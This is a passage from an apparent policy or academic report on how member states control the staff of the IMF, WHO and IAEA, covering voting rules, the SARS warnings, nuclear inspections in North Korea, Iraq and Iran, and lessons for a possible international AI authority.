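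The confidentiality rules help the United States because they keep most directors out of the negotiations, while American officials have other ways to follow them. The US director routinely talked to the heads of staff missions to Latin America before and after their trips. Senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

Stone tested this account on IMF programs in 96 countries from 1992 to 2002, counting how many of 19 categories of conditions applied at each review. Countries that received US aid were 39 percent more likely to have a program approved, while aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference. Countries that received more US aid also faced fewer categories of conditions, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as the average borrower. For a very vulnerable country with a capable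 government, a large increase in US aid (one standard deviation) cut the number of categories by about a third. Among countries that received no US aid, vulnerability made no difference to the number of categories.

This pattern is hard to explain by a general difference between countries that receive US aid and those that don't, because the advantage appears only when the borrower badly needs help. It is also evidence against the idea that staff impose as many conditions as they can, since they would then impose the most on desperate borrowers.

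Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore offer another explanation in *Rules for the World* (2004). They see the staff as experts who sincerely want to solve problems, but whose training and routines determine what they count as a problem. When a program fails, such experts tend to widen their diagnosis. If cutting the budget did not help, they may conclude that the banks or the state-owned companies also need reform. The organization's work then grows even though no state asked for this and no official was trying to gain power. Contracts that reward or punish the staff cannot easily specify how they understand an economy.

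The history of IMF conditions fits this account quite well. Stone notes that the share of IMF lending with substantial conditions rose from 26 percent in the 1970s to 66 percent by the end of the 1980s. A 1998 program for Ukraine had 227 prior actions and performance criteria. But the IMF was also taking on new kinds of borrowers in these years, including former communist countries that needed new institutions. More specific evidence comes from Stone's finding that poor countries received broader conditions. Their weak bargaining position did not explain this, because the countries most eager to borrow received fewer conditions. Stone thinks the most plausible reason is that staff believed poor countries needed more reform.

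The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Large shareholders disagree | A US ally is in trouble | A program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff exploit disagreement | Terms move toward what staff want | Terms soften if the large shareholders agree that they should | Little changes unless members unite to demand it |
| The United States intervenes | Little effect on ordinary loans | Terms soften after contact with US officials | Enforcement loosens for allies |
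| Staff follow professional beliefs | Little effect | Little effect if the economic facts are the same | Staff add conditions in new areas |

Each explanation may be right about different loans. To tell which one fits a given loan, researchers could compare the staff's first negotiating brief with the final program and check who contacted the staff in between. If the terms softened after a call from the US Treasury, that would support Stone's explanation. Researchers could also check whether loan conditions change when a mission chief with different training takes over the same country. If they do, and the shareholders' interests have stayed the same, professional beliefs probably explain the change.

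Principal-agent scholars can answer Barnett and Finnemore by treating an agent's beliefs as part of what it wants. On this view, the member states chose their agent by hiring economists with a particular training, and can leave the staff alone because they already know what economists trained that way will do. Copelovitch considers the two approaches complementary.

This answer works only if scholars establish the staff's beliefs from evidence other than the loans, such as the staff's training or internal papers. It also assumes that governments can foresee what the staff they hire will want. They may have hired economists to deal with exchange rates and budgets without expecting the same people to later want to reform banks and privatize companies.

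### How staff can favor a state without taking orders

Staff may favor a powerful state even if they have no policy aims of their own and the state never contacts them about a particular decision. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021) shows this in an early version of the development-lender model described in the first section. The model is based on the World Bank, where staff also draft proposals for a board with weighted votes.

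In the model, the staff want only to get projects approved, while the powerful state wants political value and the other members want development. Preparing each proposal takes the staff effort, and they lose reputation if the board votes it down.

The United States holds 16.49 percent of IMF votes. If a proposal needs a simple majority and the United States supports it, the proposal needs about 40 percent of the other members' votes to pass. If the United States opposes it, the proposal needs about 60 percent of them. If the American share were 30 percent, these figures would be about 29 and 71 percent, so a larger share makes the powerful state's support more valuable.

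Suppose the staff gain 10 from an approved project, spend 1 on each proposal and lose another 5 if the proposal is rejected. If p is the chance of approval, their expected gain is 10p − 1 − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 6. They will therefore propose a project when its chance of approval is at least 40 percent. A mediocre project might have a 50 percent chance with the powerful state's support and a 30 percent chance without it, so the staff will propose it only if that state supports it.

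The projects that the powerful state supports are therefore worse for development on average, even though that state does not object to good projects. The other members know about the bias and accept it because they benefit from the powerful state's money and the staff's advice, but they leave if it grows too large.

The model complicates Stone's account because lenient terms for American allies could result either from American intervention or from staff who know what the United States wants and act without instructions. The known cases of Treasury involvement show that intervention happens, but not how often staff make it unnecessary by acting first. Banning governments from contacting the staff of an AI authority would therefore not be enough to make its inspectors impartial, because they could still guess which findings a powerful state would try to defeat.

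### What weighted votes buy, and what they cost

The IMF's voting rules give the United States good reasons to stay. Other members cannot change the rules without its consent, and it can usually get help for an ally in a crisis. The Trump administration has tried to redirect the IMF rather than leave it. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the IMF to look harder at "non-market policies and practices and exchange rates", as IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports. The United States has probably also stayed because it benefits from a stable world economy.

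This arrangement disadvantages other members, and some of them trust the IMF less as a result. According to Stone, several countries built up their own currency reserves after the crises of the 1990s so that they would not need to borrow from the IMF again. By 2008 the IMF had so few borrowers that it planned to cut its payroll by 15 percent. But its lending rose from $12 billion in 2008 to nearly $250 billion in 2012, because governments in a severe crisis had few other lenders.

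China accounted for 17.7 percent of the world economy in 2024, and the gap between that share and its share of IMF votes is the largest of any member. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says that frustration over votes is widely seen as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. A rival lender can coexist with the IMF, and borrowers may gain from having both. A rival AI authority with looser rules would do more damage, because companies and governments could choose whichever authority restricted them less.

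Giving China more votes is difficult because any share it gains must come from another member. Applying the 2010 formula again would reportedly raise China's share by more than 7 percentage points and lower the American share by about 2.5, which would end the American veto (GlobalCapital, *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*). The next chance for a large change is a review in 2028. The Atlantic Council (2024) expects the review to look illegitimate if it leaves the shares unchanged, but the United States can block any change.

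Spreading the votes more evenly might not make lending less political either. Copelovitch expects this to replace the interests of today's large shareholders with those of others, and to give the staff more room to act on their own as the shareholders' aims diverge.

Stone's account also suggests that the IMF is only a limited model for an AI authority. In Stone's view, states delegate a lot to the IMF because their conflicts over it are mostly brief and concern exceptions for particular borrowers. When a conflict is deep and lasting, weaker states will not give an organization much power because they fear the strongest state will capture it. The United States and China both seem likely to see their rivalry over AI as lasting. Weighted votes might persuade the state that is ahead to join an AI authority, but they would also give the other state a reason to keep the authority weak.

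## The WHO: a secretariat that acted ahead of its members

IMF staff cannot lend money until the Executive Board approves, but WHO staff can publish a disease warning without such approval. In 2003 they used this freedom in ways that no written rule authorized. Political scientists often cite the episode as a case of agency slack, though most member states may have wanted what the staff did.

### Who decides and who pays

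The WHO's member states meet every year in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote. The Assembly decides most questions by simple majority and important ones, including the budget, by two-thirds. A 34-member Executive Board prepares the Assembly's work and nominates the director-general, whom the Assembly appoints. The secretariat has always been able to hire staff without members' explicit approval, according to *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (2017).

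The director-general does not fully control the organization. Its six regional offices largely govern themselves, because the member states of each region choose their own regional director, who appoints the field staff there.

Members pay dues, which the UN calculates mainly from the size of each member's economy. The rest of the WHO's funding comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations and others, who earmark most of it for particular programs. According to the WHO, dues made up only 16 percent of the approved budget in 2020–2021. In 2022 the members agreed to raise them in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–2031.

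Dues make up 40 percent of the WHO's $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–2027, as Health Policy Watch reports in *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. The share rose partly because the WHO cut the budget from a planned $5.3 billion, of which the same dues would have covered only 32 percent. The WHO separately raises about $2 billion more from donors for emergency operations and polio programs. Dues cover about 27 percent of the combined budget.

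The members are a collective principal for the money from dues, while the donors of earmarked grants are multiple principals. A secretariat that depends on these grants may therefore neglect work that the Assembly has approved but no donor wants to fund.

### How donors tried to regain control

In the 1980s the secretariat promoted health programs that developing countries favored. The United States accused it of exceeding its mandate, spending too much and managing badly. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (Heldt 2017) examines how members tried to regain control of the WHO, especially in the 1990s, and compares this with a later dispute in the European Union.

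The members cut the WHO's regular budget and moved money into earmarked funds, which grew from 40 percent of the WHO's budget in 1980 to more than 70 percent by 2011. The Reagan administration gave the World Bank more money for health work than the WHO's annual budget. The WHO's permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998. UN inspectors also reviewed the organization, but the secretariat agreed to carry out only about a third of their recommendations.

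These measures had little effect on the regional offices. In the 1990s even headquarters knew little about how the regions spent their money. When the African office refused to give the WHO's external auditor the information she asked for, she resigned. The Assembly could not threaten to dismiss regional directors, because it did not choose them.

In the European dispute, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker began talks with Greece in 2015 about a short-term loan that several governments opposed. The Commission already reported regularly to committees of finance ministers and their officials, so these governments could follow its work. Germany and the Netherlands discussed taking powers away from the Commission, and according to Heldt this brought it back under control.

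Heldt concludes that members regain control more easily when power inside an organization is not fragmented, when they monitor it centrally through their own committees, and when they can credibly threaten sanctions such as budget cuts. The Commission met all three conditions. Power inside the WHO was fragmented, and its members relied more on outside reviewers to monitor it. The threat of budget cuts also weakened as the secretariat found other donors. In 2014 the Gates Foundation gave it $256 million, compared with $300 million from the United States.

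A comparison of two organizations that differ in so many ways cannot show which condition mattered most. Separate evidence on fragmentation comes from Graham's *International organizations as collective agents*, which studied the WHO's work on health systems from 1982 to 2008 and found that fragmentation made members less able to screen, oversee and punish staff. The European governments' success was also less complete than it seems, because in July 2015 EU members themselves approved a short-term loan to Greece from the fund that Juncker had wanted to use.

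Earmarking gave the WHO's donors real power, but mostly over individual programs. A government can stop paying for a program it dislikes, but this doesn't help it find out how a regional office spends the rest of the office's money.

### SARS

SARS, a new lung disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people. The WHO's rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They gave the WHO no authority to publish outbreak information from sources other than governments.

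The staff had already gone beyond these rules. In 1970 Guinea ignored repeated requests to report a cholera outbreak, so director-general Marcolino Candau announced it without Guinea's permission. From 1997 the secretariat searched news and other unofficial sources for signs of outbreaks, a practice the Assembly did not formally approve until 2001. Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* describes both cases as steps toward the WHO's response to SARS.

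In February 2003 the WHO learned of the disease later named SARS. Unofficial reports suggested that it had started in China's Guangdong province and was still spreading there. China kept WHO staff out of the province, and WHO officials publicly criticized China, though they had rarely criticized a member that way before. On March 12 the WHO issued a global alert. Over the following weeks it advised travelers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto, Taiwan and parts of China, and set conditions for lifting the advice. China and Canada complained. Some WHO staff had also opposed the warnings, because a false alarm would have damaged the organization's reputation.

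Cortell and Peterson cite the legal scholar David Fidler, who points out that the travel advice went beyond even the new powers the WHO was then requesting. The WHO had proposed to make recommendations to governments, but during SARS it advised travelers directly, and they could cancel their trips regardless of what their governments thought.

### Why the staff could do it

Cortell and Peterson attribute the WHO's behavior to its staffing and voting rules. Staffing affects what an organization's employees want. Most WHO staff are health professionals with similar training, and they may see themselves as serving the world's patients as well as its governments. Officials on loan from national governments are less likely to develop a common outlook.

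Voting rules affect whether staff can get what they want. As in the worked example with three states, Cortell and Peterson expect staff to be freest when they can act without prior approval and many states must agree to reverse their actions. If a smaller group of states can reverse those actions, staff do better to persuade that group first.

How much the WHO's staff depend on member states varies by subject. The budget needs a two-thirds vote, so the staff have to find allies. In 1981, the Assembly adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes that WHO staff had worked on for years. The Reagan administration, which had only one vote, opposed the code. But when the staff publish expert advice, no group of states can overturn it.

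The World Trade Organization decides by consensus, which protected its Appellate Body in a different way. The Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. It let private lawyers represent governments and accepted written arguments from nongovernmental organizations. Many members disliked its accepting these arguments, but they could reject a ruling only if every member agreed, including the one that had won.

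These opportunities only partly explain the WHO's actions, because its staff had been free to publish expert advice for half a century before SARS and had seldom defied a government so openly. Cortell and Peterson (2006) conclude in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?* that even agents capable of slack usually do what their members intend. By 2003 the internet had made outbreaks harder to hide, and critics had attacked the WHO for its slow progress on AIDS. The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, was a former prime minister of Norway and probably less afraid of governments than most officials.

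Agents can also try to gain more freedom to act. *How agents matter*, Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby's chapter in the 2006 volume, argues that scholars have paid much more attention to how principals control agents than to how agents get around those controls. One method is to reinterpret the rules. In 1970 Candau admitted to acting outside the Regulations but said that the WHO's constitution, which gives it the task of fighting epidemics, made the announcement necessary. Asked in an interview where the WHO's mandate for its SARS warnings came from, Brundtland's successor, J. W. Lee, answered that in a sense it was "the truth".

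An agent can also court third parties. Hawkins and Jacoby (2007), in *Agent permeability, principal delegation and the European Court of Human Rights*, call outsiders' access to an agent's decisions "permeability". It depends on who can take part, how close they get to the important decisions, and how much they can find out. Outsiders bring information and arguments that the agent can use against its principals' wishes, but if permeability is very high, they may capture the agent. Heldt and colleagues also found that wide third-party access was part of one path to slack in their study of sixteen UN institutions.

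During the SARS outbreak, WHO staff used unofficial reports so that they no longer had to rely on China for information, and their advice reached travelers through the news media. Governments that foresee staff using outsiders in this way may delegate more cautiously. In Hawkins and Jacoby's case study, European states gave the European Court of Human Rights authority in stages, watching how it behaved before giving it more.

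### What the 2005 Regulations allow

In May 2003 the Assembly unanimously asked the director-general to take unofficial reports into account and to alert the world to serious threats after informing the government concerned. Two years later it adopted new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. They cover any event that might become an international emergency, including outbreaks of unknown diseases. Once a government concludes that such an event is happening on its territory, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

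The Regulations also set out what the secretariat may do if a government stays silent:

1. It may use reports from other sources, but it must first consult the government and ask it to verify them.
2. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's offer of help, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.
3. The director-general may declare an international emergency, after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. Neither of them has a veto.
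4. The director-general may then issue temporary recommendations, including advice on travel. They do not bind governments, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

In the terms of the first section, the staff acted on autonomy in 2003, and the members then turned much of it into discretion by writing the power to warn into the rules, with procedures and time limits. They gave the WHO no power to enter a country without that country's consent or to punish one that hides an outbreak.

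The director-general still has a lot of room for judgment. In January 2020 the expert committee was divided over whether COVID-19 was an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited another week before declaring one. In July 2022 most of the experts on a similar committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, but Tedros declared it anyway. Villarreal (2022) calls for more accountability in how the WHO uses these powers, and emergency powers for an AI authority would raise the same accountability problem.

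### Was it slack?

Whether the SARS warnings were slack depends on what the members wanted in March 2003. There are several ways to find out, and they give different answers:

| Test | Answer for SARS | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the written rules allow it? | Not explicitly | Rules cannot cover every case, and the WHO's constitution gave it a broad task |
| Did members object? | China and Canada did | One or two members are not the collective principal |
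| Did members approve afterwards? | Yes, unanimously | They already knew how it had turned out |
| Did members add controls? | Yes, in 2005 | They also added powers |

The last test resembles Heldt's, which counts slack as present when principals have to do more to control their agent. But members might also add controls because they have given an obedient agent a bigger job. They may also fail to agree on new controls, so slack can be serious even when the rules have not changed.

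Later approval is the best evidence that the members wanted the warnings, but it depends partly on luck. Suppose members think a travel warning is justified when the chance of a dangerous epidemic is at least 30 percent, while the staff issue one at 20 percent. Each warning issued at 20 percent is slack by the members' standard. Yet one in five of these epidemics will turn out to be dangerous, and the members will probably thank the staff for those warnings, though they will complain about false alarms in the other four cases.

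The 2005 Regulations give a little evidence of what members wanted, because members wrote them after the crisis with future outbreaks in mind. Members kept the WHO's power to warn, so most of them probably wanted it to be able to issue alerts like the one of March 12. They also required it to consult the affected government first and put time limits on its recommendations, which suggests they were less comfortable with how the staff had given travel advice. The global alert therefore looks like something members wanted but had not written down, while the travel advice is closer to slack. Records of what governments told the WHO before it acted would be better evidence than anything they said afterwards.

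The same difficulty affects any count of how often international staff disobey. Scholars notice a public clash with China much more easily than a country office that does too little. If shirking is harder to see than slippage, studies that rely on known disputes will miss much of the shirking.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

During SARS, China and Canada complained that the WHO did too much, whereas the main complaint in 2020 was that it did too little. The United States accused it of deferring to China and cut its funding, and more than 100 countries asked for an inquiry into its response, as *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (2020) notes. *The World Health Organization and the Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Good 2021) finds a mixture of success and failure.

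Some of the delay came from the rules, which require staff to consult a government before using unofficial reports and so give them a reason to stay on good terms with it. The independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the WHO could have declared an emergency about a week earlier. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and inspect sites at short notice. Members have not given the WHO a general right to enter their territory.

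The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 instead states that nothing in it gives the WHO secretariat or the director-general authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies. It specifically rules out orders to ban travelers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. The WHO had no such authority before, so the clause probably served mainly to reassure governments whose voters feared that the WHO would gain it.

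Some governments were not reassured. The Assembly approved the agreement with 124 votes in favor, while 11 countries abstained, including Russia, Italy and Poland, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The United States did not vote, and its government has also said it will no longer be bound by the International Health Regulations, which members amended again in 2024.

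### The American withdrawal

President Trump gave a year's notice of withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and the United States has considered itself out since January 2026, though its legal position is less clear. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it allowed withdrawal provided the country gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current fiscal year. Bosi, in *Can the US Leave the WHO*, put the unpaid dues at at least $133 million in early 2026 and concluded that the withdrawal did not meet Congress's conditions.

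The other members have mostly avoided the question. The Executive Board did not rule on it in February 2026, and diplomats told Asharq Al-Awsat that they preferred to leave it in a "grey zone" (*WHO Kicks off Annual Assembly Amid Hantavirus, Ebola Crises*). In May the Assembly decided to suspend the American vote from 2027 if the debt remains unpaid. *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (Health Policy Watch) quotes Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former legal counsel, as saying that the WHO has not accepted the withdrawal.

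The financial effects are much clearer. Because it lost its largest contributor, the WHO cut its base budget by about a fifth, to the current $4.2 billion. By March 2026 more than 2,500 staff had left, about half of them because the WHO had abolished their posts. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) also reports a $553 million gap in the budget for emergency operations. A reserve fund for the first days of an outbreak had less than $20 million, though it should hold $100 million.

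Withdrawal is a crude way to control an agent. The United States could have stopped paying for programs it disliked and kept its vote. By leaving, it also weakened the disease monitoring that protects Americans and gave up its formal say over how the WHO changes. But its vote gave it little power, since each WHO member has one vote regardless of size, while at the IMF the United States can block major decisions. This may be one reason it left the WHO and stayed in the IMF, though the WHO also became a political target during the pandemic.

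The remaining members raised their dues by 20 percent in 2025, for the second budget in a row. If they keep raising them and pay on time, the secretariat will depend more on the members as a group and less on single donors. But the WHO has been collecting only about 70 percent of its dues, and other governments are cutting back too. Germany plans to spend less on global health in 2027, though its dues to the WHO will rise slightly (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*).

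In May 2025 China promised the WHO $500 million over five years, which would increase its influence if it paid. In October 2026 Lin Chang-yueh of the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that there was no record of any payment. China has also put forward a candidate to succeed Tedros. The Assembly will choose the next director-general in May 2027. The United States will have no vote unless it pays its debt before then.

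## The IAEA: inspectors answering to a divided board

At the WHO, the director-general both assesses an outbreak and declares an emergency. The IAEA splits these jobs. Its secretariat inspects nuclear plants and reports the results, but only the 35 member states on its Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its obligations, and only the UN Security Council can impose UN sanctions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls these inspections the most frequently cited model for international AI governance.

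### Who does what

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread civil nuclear technology and keep it out of weapons. The second task grew after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

A government declares its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh uranium, check cameras and seals, and swab surfaces for stray particles, then compare the results with the declaration. If they find a breach, the director-general passes their report to the Board. Each Board member has one vote, and a majority of those voting can find the country in non-compliance. The Board reports such cases to the Security Council, where action needs nine of the 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

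States therefore don't vote on the measurements, which lets them delegate the fact-finding while keeping the judgment for themselves. Under the first section's calculation, a principal should give its agent more discretion the more it needs the agent's knowledge. Governments badly need outsiders to measure a rival's uranium, but they need much less help deciding whether to punish the rival, and they are more likely to disagree about that decision.

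The two jobs are hard to separate completely, because the staff choose the words that describe the facts to the Board. In November 2003 director-general Mohamed ElBaradei reported a long list of secret nuclear work in Iran. He described "breaches" but avoided the term "non-compliance", and added that there was so far no evidence of a link to weapons. American officials disputed this. Britain, France and Germany wanted time to negotiate with Iran, and the milder wording suited them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in 2005, and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

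### The limits on inspectors

Inspectors have only the access that each country's safeguards agreement gives them. Under the standard agreement for NPT members, routine inspections cover agreed points in plants the country has declared. Brown (2012) notes in *Controlling "the Absolute Weapon"* that the secretariat negotiates each agreement and the Board approves it, but the more detailed arrangements under it do not go to the Board. The staff therefore settle much of the practical detail themselves.

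If routine visits leave questions unanswered, the director-general can request a "special inspection" of other places. The country can refuse, and then the Board has to decide whether to insist. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

A country may also reject any inspector, even one who has worked there for years. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, protested but could not overrule the decision. If rejections make inspections impossible, the director-general can only take the matter to the Board.

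Confidentiality rules require the staff to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and their reports on individual countries go to member states rather than the public. These reports often leak. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report sent to members the same day.

The Board and the full membership control the budget, which needs a two-thirds vote. Safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year. Most of this comes from members' dues, which are not tied to particular projects, so single donors have less influence over inspectors than over the WHO's programs. Some members do give extra money for purposes they choose, though.

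The IAEA has no spies and depends partly on intelligence from member states to learn about undeclared sites. A government that provides tips can influence where inspectors look, and it can withhold what it knows about friendly governments.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, on one occasion in 1990. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it had declared. Two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex seemed likely to hold waste that could settle the question.

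The United States wanted inspectors to see these sites, while North Korea insisted that they were military and unrelated to nuclear work. In February 1993 director-general Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused, the secretariat showed the Board American satellite images that indicated an effort to hide one of the sites. North Korea complained that the agency was using a hostile country's intelligence.

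The complaint had some force, because the staff could not have produced these images themselves. But their suspicion came from their own samples, and the images only helped them decide where to look next. The case would have been much easier to dismiss as American propaganda if it had started with the images.

The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea instead announced that it would leave the NPT, and on April 1 the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. At the Security Council, China could have used its veto but abstained on a mild resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider.

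The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. Their 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium plants and postponed the inspection of the two sites for years. The United States had been the inspection's strongest supporter, but it accepted the delay because it wanted the freeze more. Inspectors never saw the sites, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

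The secretariat did its part well by catching a false declaration within a year, but what happened next depended on a bargain in which it had no say.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In late 2002 the United States wanted the Security Council to authorize a war against Iraq, and needed inspectors to report that Iraq still had banned weapons programs. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons, while a separate UN commission under Blix, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. France, Russia and others wanted to give the inspectors more time.

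ElBaradei's reports contradicted the American case. In January 2003 he told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States had supplied documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. IAEA staff checked the names and dates in the documents against public records and concluded that the documents were forged. ElBaradei announced this in March. Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month without the Council's authorization and found no active nuclear weapons program.

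Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, asks why the United States, despite its power, could do so little to influence the inspectors. Tierney argues that they worked for the Security Council as a collective principal, so the United States could instruct them only through a Council resolution. Some American critics concluded that the inspectors were incompetent or biased, but on Tierney's view they did the job the Council had given them, and the United States was wrong to think it was their only principal.

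This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hawkins and colleagues, in a chapter Tierney co-wrote, that these inspectors had little autonomy. Council members put pressure on the inspectors, but in 2003 the pressure did not change their main findings. Strong pressure is therefore poor evidence of control, especially when other members are pressing the opposite way.

The inspectors' methods also compare well with the alternatives. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that UN inspectors were largely right about Iraq while national intelligence services were wrong. In the 1990s, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret biological program through detective work and reported it four months before the defector Hussein Kamel left the country. A second Carnegie article (2004) puts the 1990s UN commission's budget at $25–30 million a year, against about $900 million for the first year of the American search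 after the invasion. The American team worked in much more dangerous conditions, so the gap exaggerates the difference in efficiency.

The United States failed in 2005 to stop ElBaradei's reappointment, though it had already removed the head of another inspection body, the OPCW.

### Why independent findings carry information

Tierney explains why the United States could not control the inspectors, and Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* helps explain why other governments took notice of them. Thompson asks why powerful states bring plans for sanctions or war to international organizations when they could act alone. Foreign leaders and voters do not know whether such a state has limited aims or is using a threat as an excuse. Support from a neutral organization, which Thompson defines as one whose members hold varied and representative views, gives them some evidence that the aims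 are limited, because the organization might have refused. The argument is about the Security Council, but we can extend it to inspectors.

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons program. Independent inspectors report a violation in 80 percent of cases where there is a program, and mistakenly report one in 10 percent of cases where there isn't. If they report a violation, the government should raise its estimate to about 77 percent. If they report none, it should lower it to about 9 percent.

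Now suppose that a powerful state wants the inspectors to report a violation and controls them completely. They always report one, so the estimate stays at 30 percent. If the state controls the report only half the time and the inspectors report honestly otherwise, a reported violation raises the estimate only to about 41 percent.

A report of no violation would still lower it to 9 percent, because the inspectors would never have written it under orders. ElBaradei's findings may have been so awkward for the United States because nobody could suspect the IAEA of clearing Iraq to please Washington.

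A state that wants convincing findings therefore has to accept that some of them will go against it. Tierney argues that delegating even the power to monitor and report can change the political cost of going to war. In this case the cost was not high enough to prevent the war.

Independence is useless, though, unless inspectors can detect violations. If they reported a violation in 10 percent of cases whether or not there was a program, nobody could learn anything from their reports. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared plants but missed a large secret program, some of it at a site that inspectors were visiting.

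### The dispute over "state-level" planning

The failure in Iraq led the secretariat to change how it plans inspections. Under the older method, similar plants got similar inspections wherever they were, so countries with large civil industries, such as Japan and Canada, took up much of the staff's time. In the 2000s the staff began to plan for each country as a whole, an approach they called the state-level concept. They worked out how the country might most plausibly obtain material for a bomb and concentrated on those routes.

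The secretariat developed the concept largely on its own, as a better way to apply existing agreements. When it prepared to extend the concept to more countries in 2012, Russia objected that the Board had never approved it. Russia feared that staff would treat countries differently for political reasons and rely on intelligence from Western governments. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and others also had questions. The United States and most European governments supported the change, which was expected to move effort away from countries that caused no concern.

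Director-general Yukiya Amano gave the Board a report explaining the concept in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. He promised that the concept created no new rights or duties, that staff would use objective factors such as a country's technical capabilities, and that they would check information from other governments before relying on it. The Board "took note" of the second report in September 2014, neither approving nor rejecting it. By 2018 the secretariat had state-level plans for about 130 countries.

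As in the worked example with three states, the secretariat could act unless the Board stopped it, and Russia lacked the votes to make the Board do that. But the dispute left the staff with somewhat less freedom, because they had to describe their method in writing and can expect critics to hold them to it. Governments disagree about whether the change was agency slack, and the Board, as their collective principal, never settled the question.

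Russia's objection also points to a risk of giving inspectors discretion. If they use their judgment to treat countries differently, they have to defend each choice against the charge of bias. Treating every country alike wastes effort, but rival states that distrust the staff may prefer it.

### How the agency gained authority

Robert Brown asks how the IAEA, which many governments once dismissed, came to pass judgment on matters of war and peace. *Nuclear Authority* traces the gradual growth of the agency's authority, which Brown defined in a 2012 talk as the power to issue rules and commands that others expect they must follow. States repeatedly needed someone to handle nuclear problems for them. The IAEA made their commitments more credible, approached policy from a technical standpoint, and kept some distance from politics. As it succeeded, states came to delegate to it routinely.

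The IAEA failed in its original role as a supplier of nuclear services, and in the 1950s many countries relied instead on Euratom, a European body, or on direct agreements with supplier countries. Its first head was Sterling Cole, an American congressman. Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist, took over in 1961 and stayed for 20 years. The NPT gave the agency steady work that no single government could have done credibly.

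According to James Landreth's review for Air University Press, Brown describes the IAEA as under challenge from 1986 to 1998 and as a "nuclear authority" only after that. In the 1990s the agency verified that South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons. Its work in Iraq in 2002–03 and Libya in 2004 added to its standing. Over the same years, staff moved from checking that declarations were accurate to asking whether they were complete.

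Success cannot explain all of this growth, because members also gave the IAEA more power after it failed in Iraq before 1991, probably because they still needed an inspector and had no better one. It is also hard to tell how much of the compliance is due to the agency's authority. Countries with something to hide are a better test of that authority, since most countries do not want nuclear weapons and would pass their inspections even if they thought little of the agency.

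### Iran from 2025

Inspectors had been investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran since 2018. On May 31, 2025, the secretariat sent members a critical report, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany used as the basis for a resolution on June 12. In the resolution, the Board accused Iran of cleaning up sites and failing to give credible explanations (IAEA, 2025). It found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in two decades.

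Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. The vote probably did not cause the attack, which Israel had prepared for months, but Iran accused Grossi of helping to justify it. Within days Grossi said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began.

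Iran then suspended cooperation. Grossi negotiated a process for inspectors to return, which Iran accepted in September 2025. UN sanctions returned later that month, and in November the Board passed another resolution. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that this prompted Iran to formally cancel the agreement. Russia objected that Grossi had not asked the Board for a resolution in his report (Russian Federation, 2025). The agent had negotiated a way for inspectors to return, but some of its principals put more weight on condemning Iran. The deal was already in trouble, though, so inspectors might not have returned even without the resolution.

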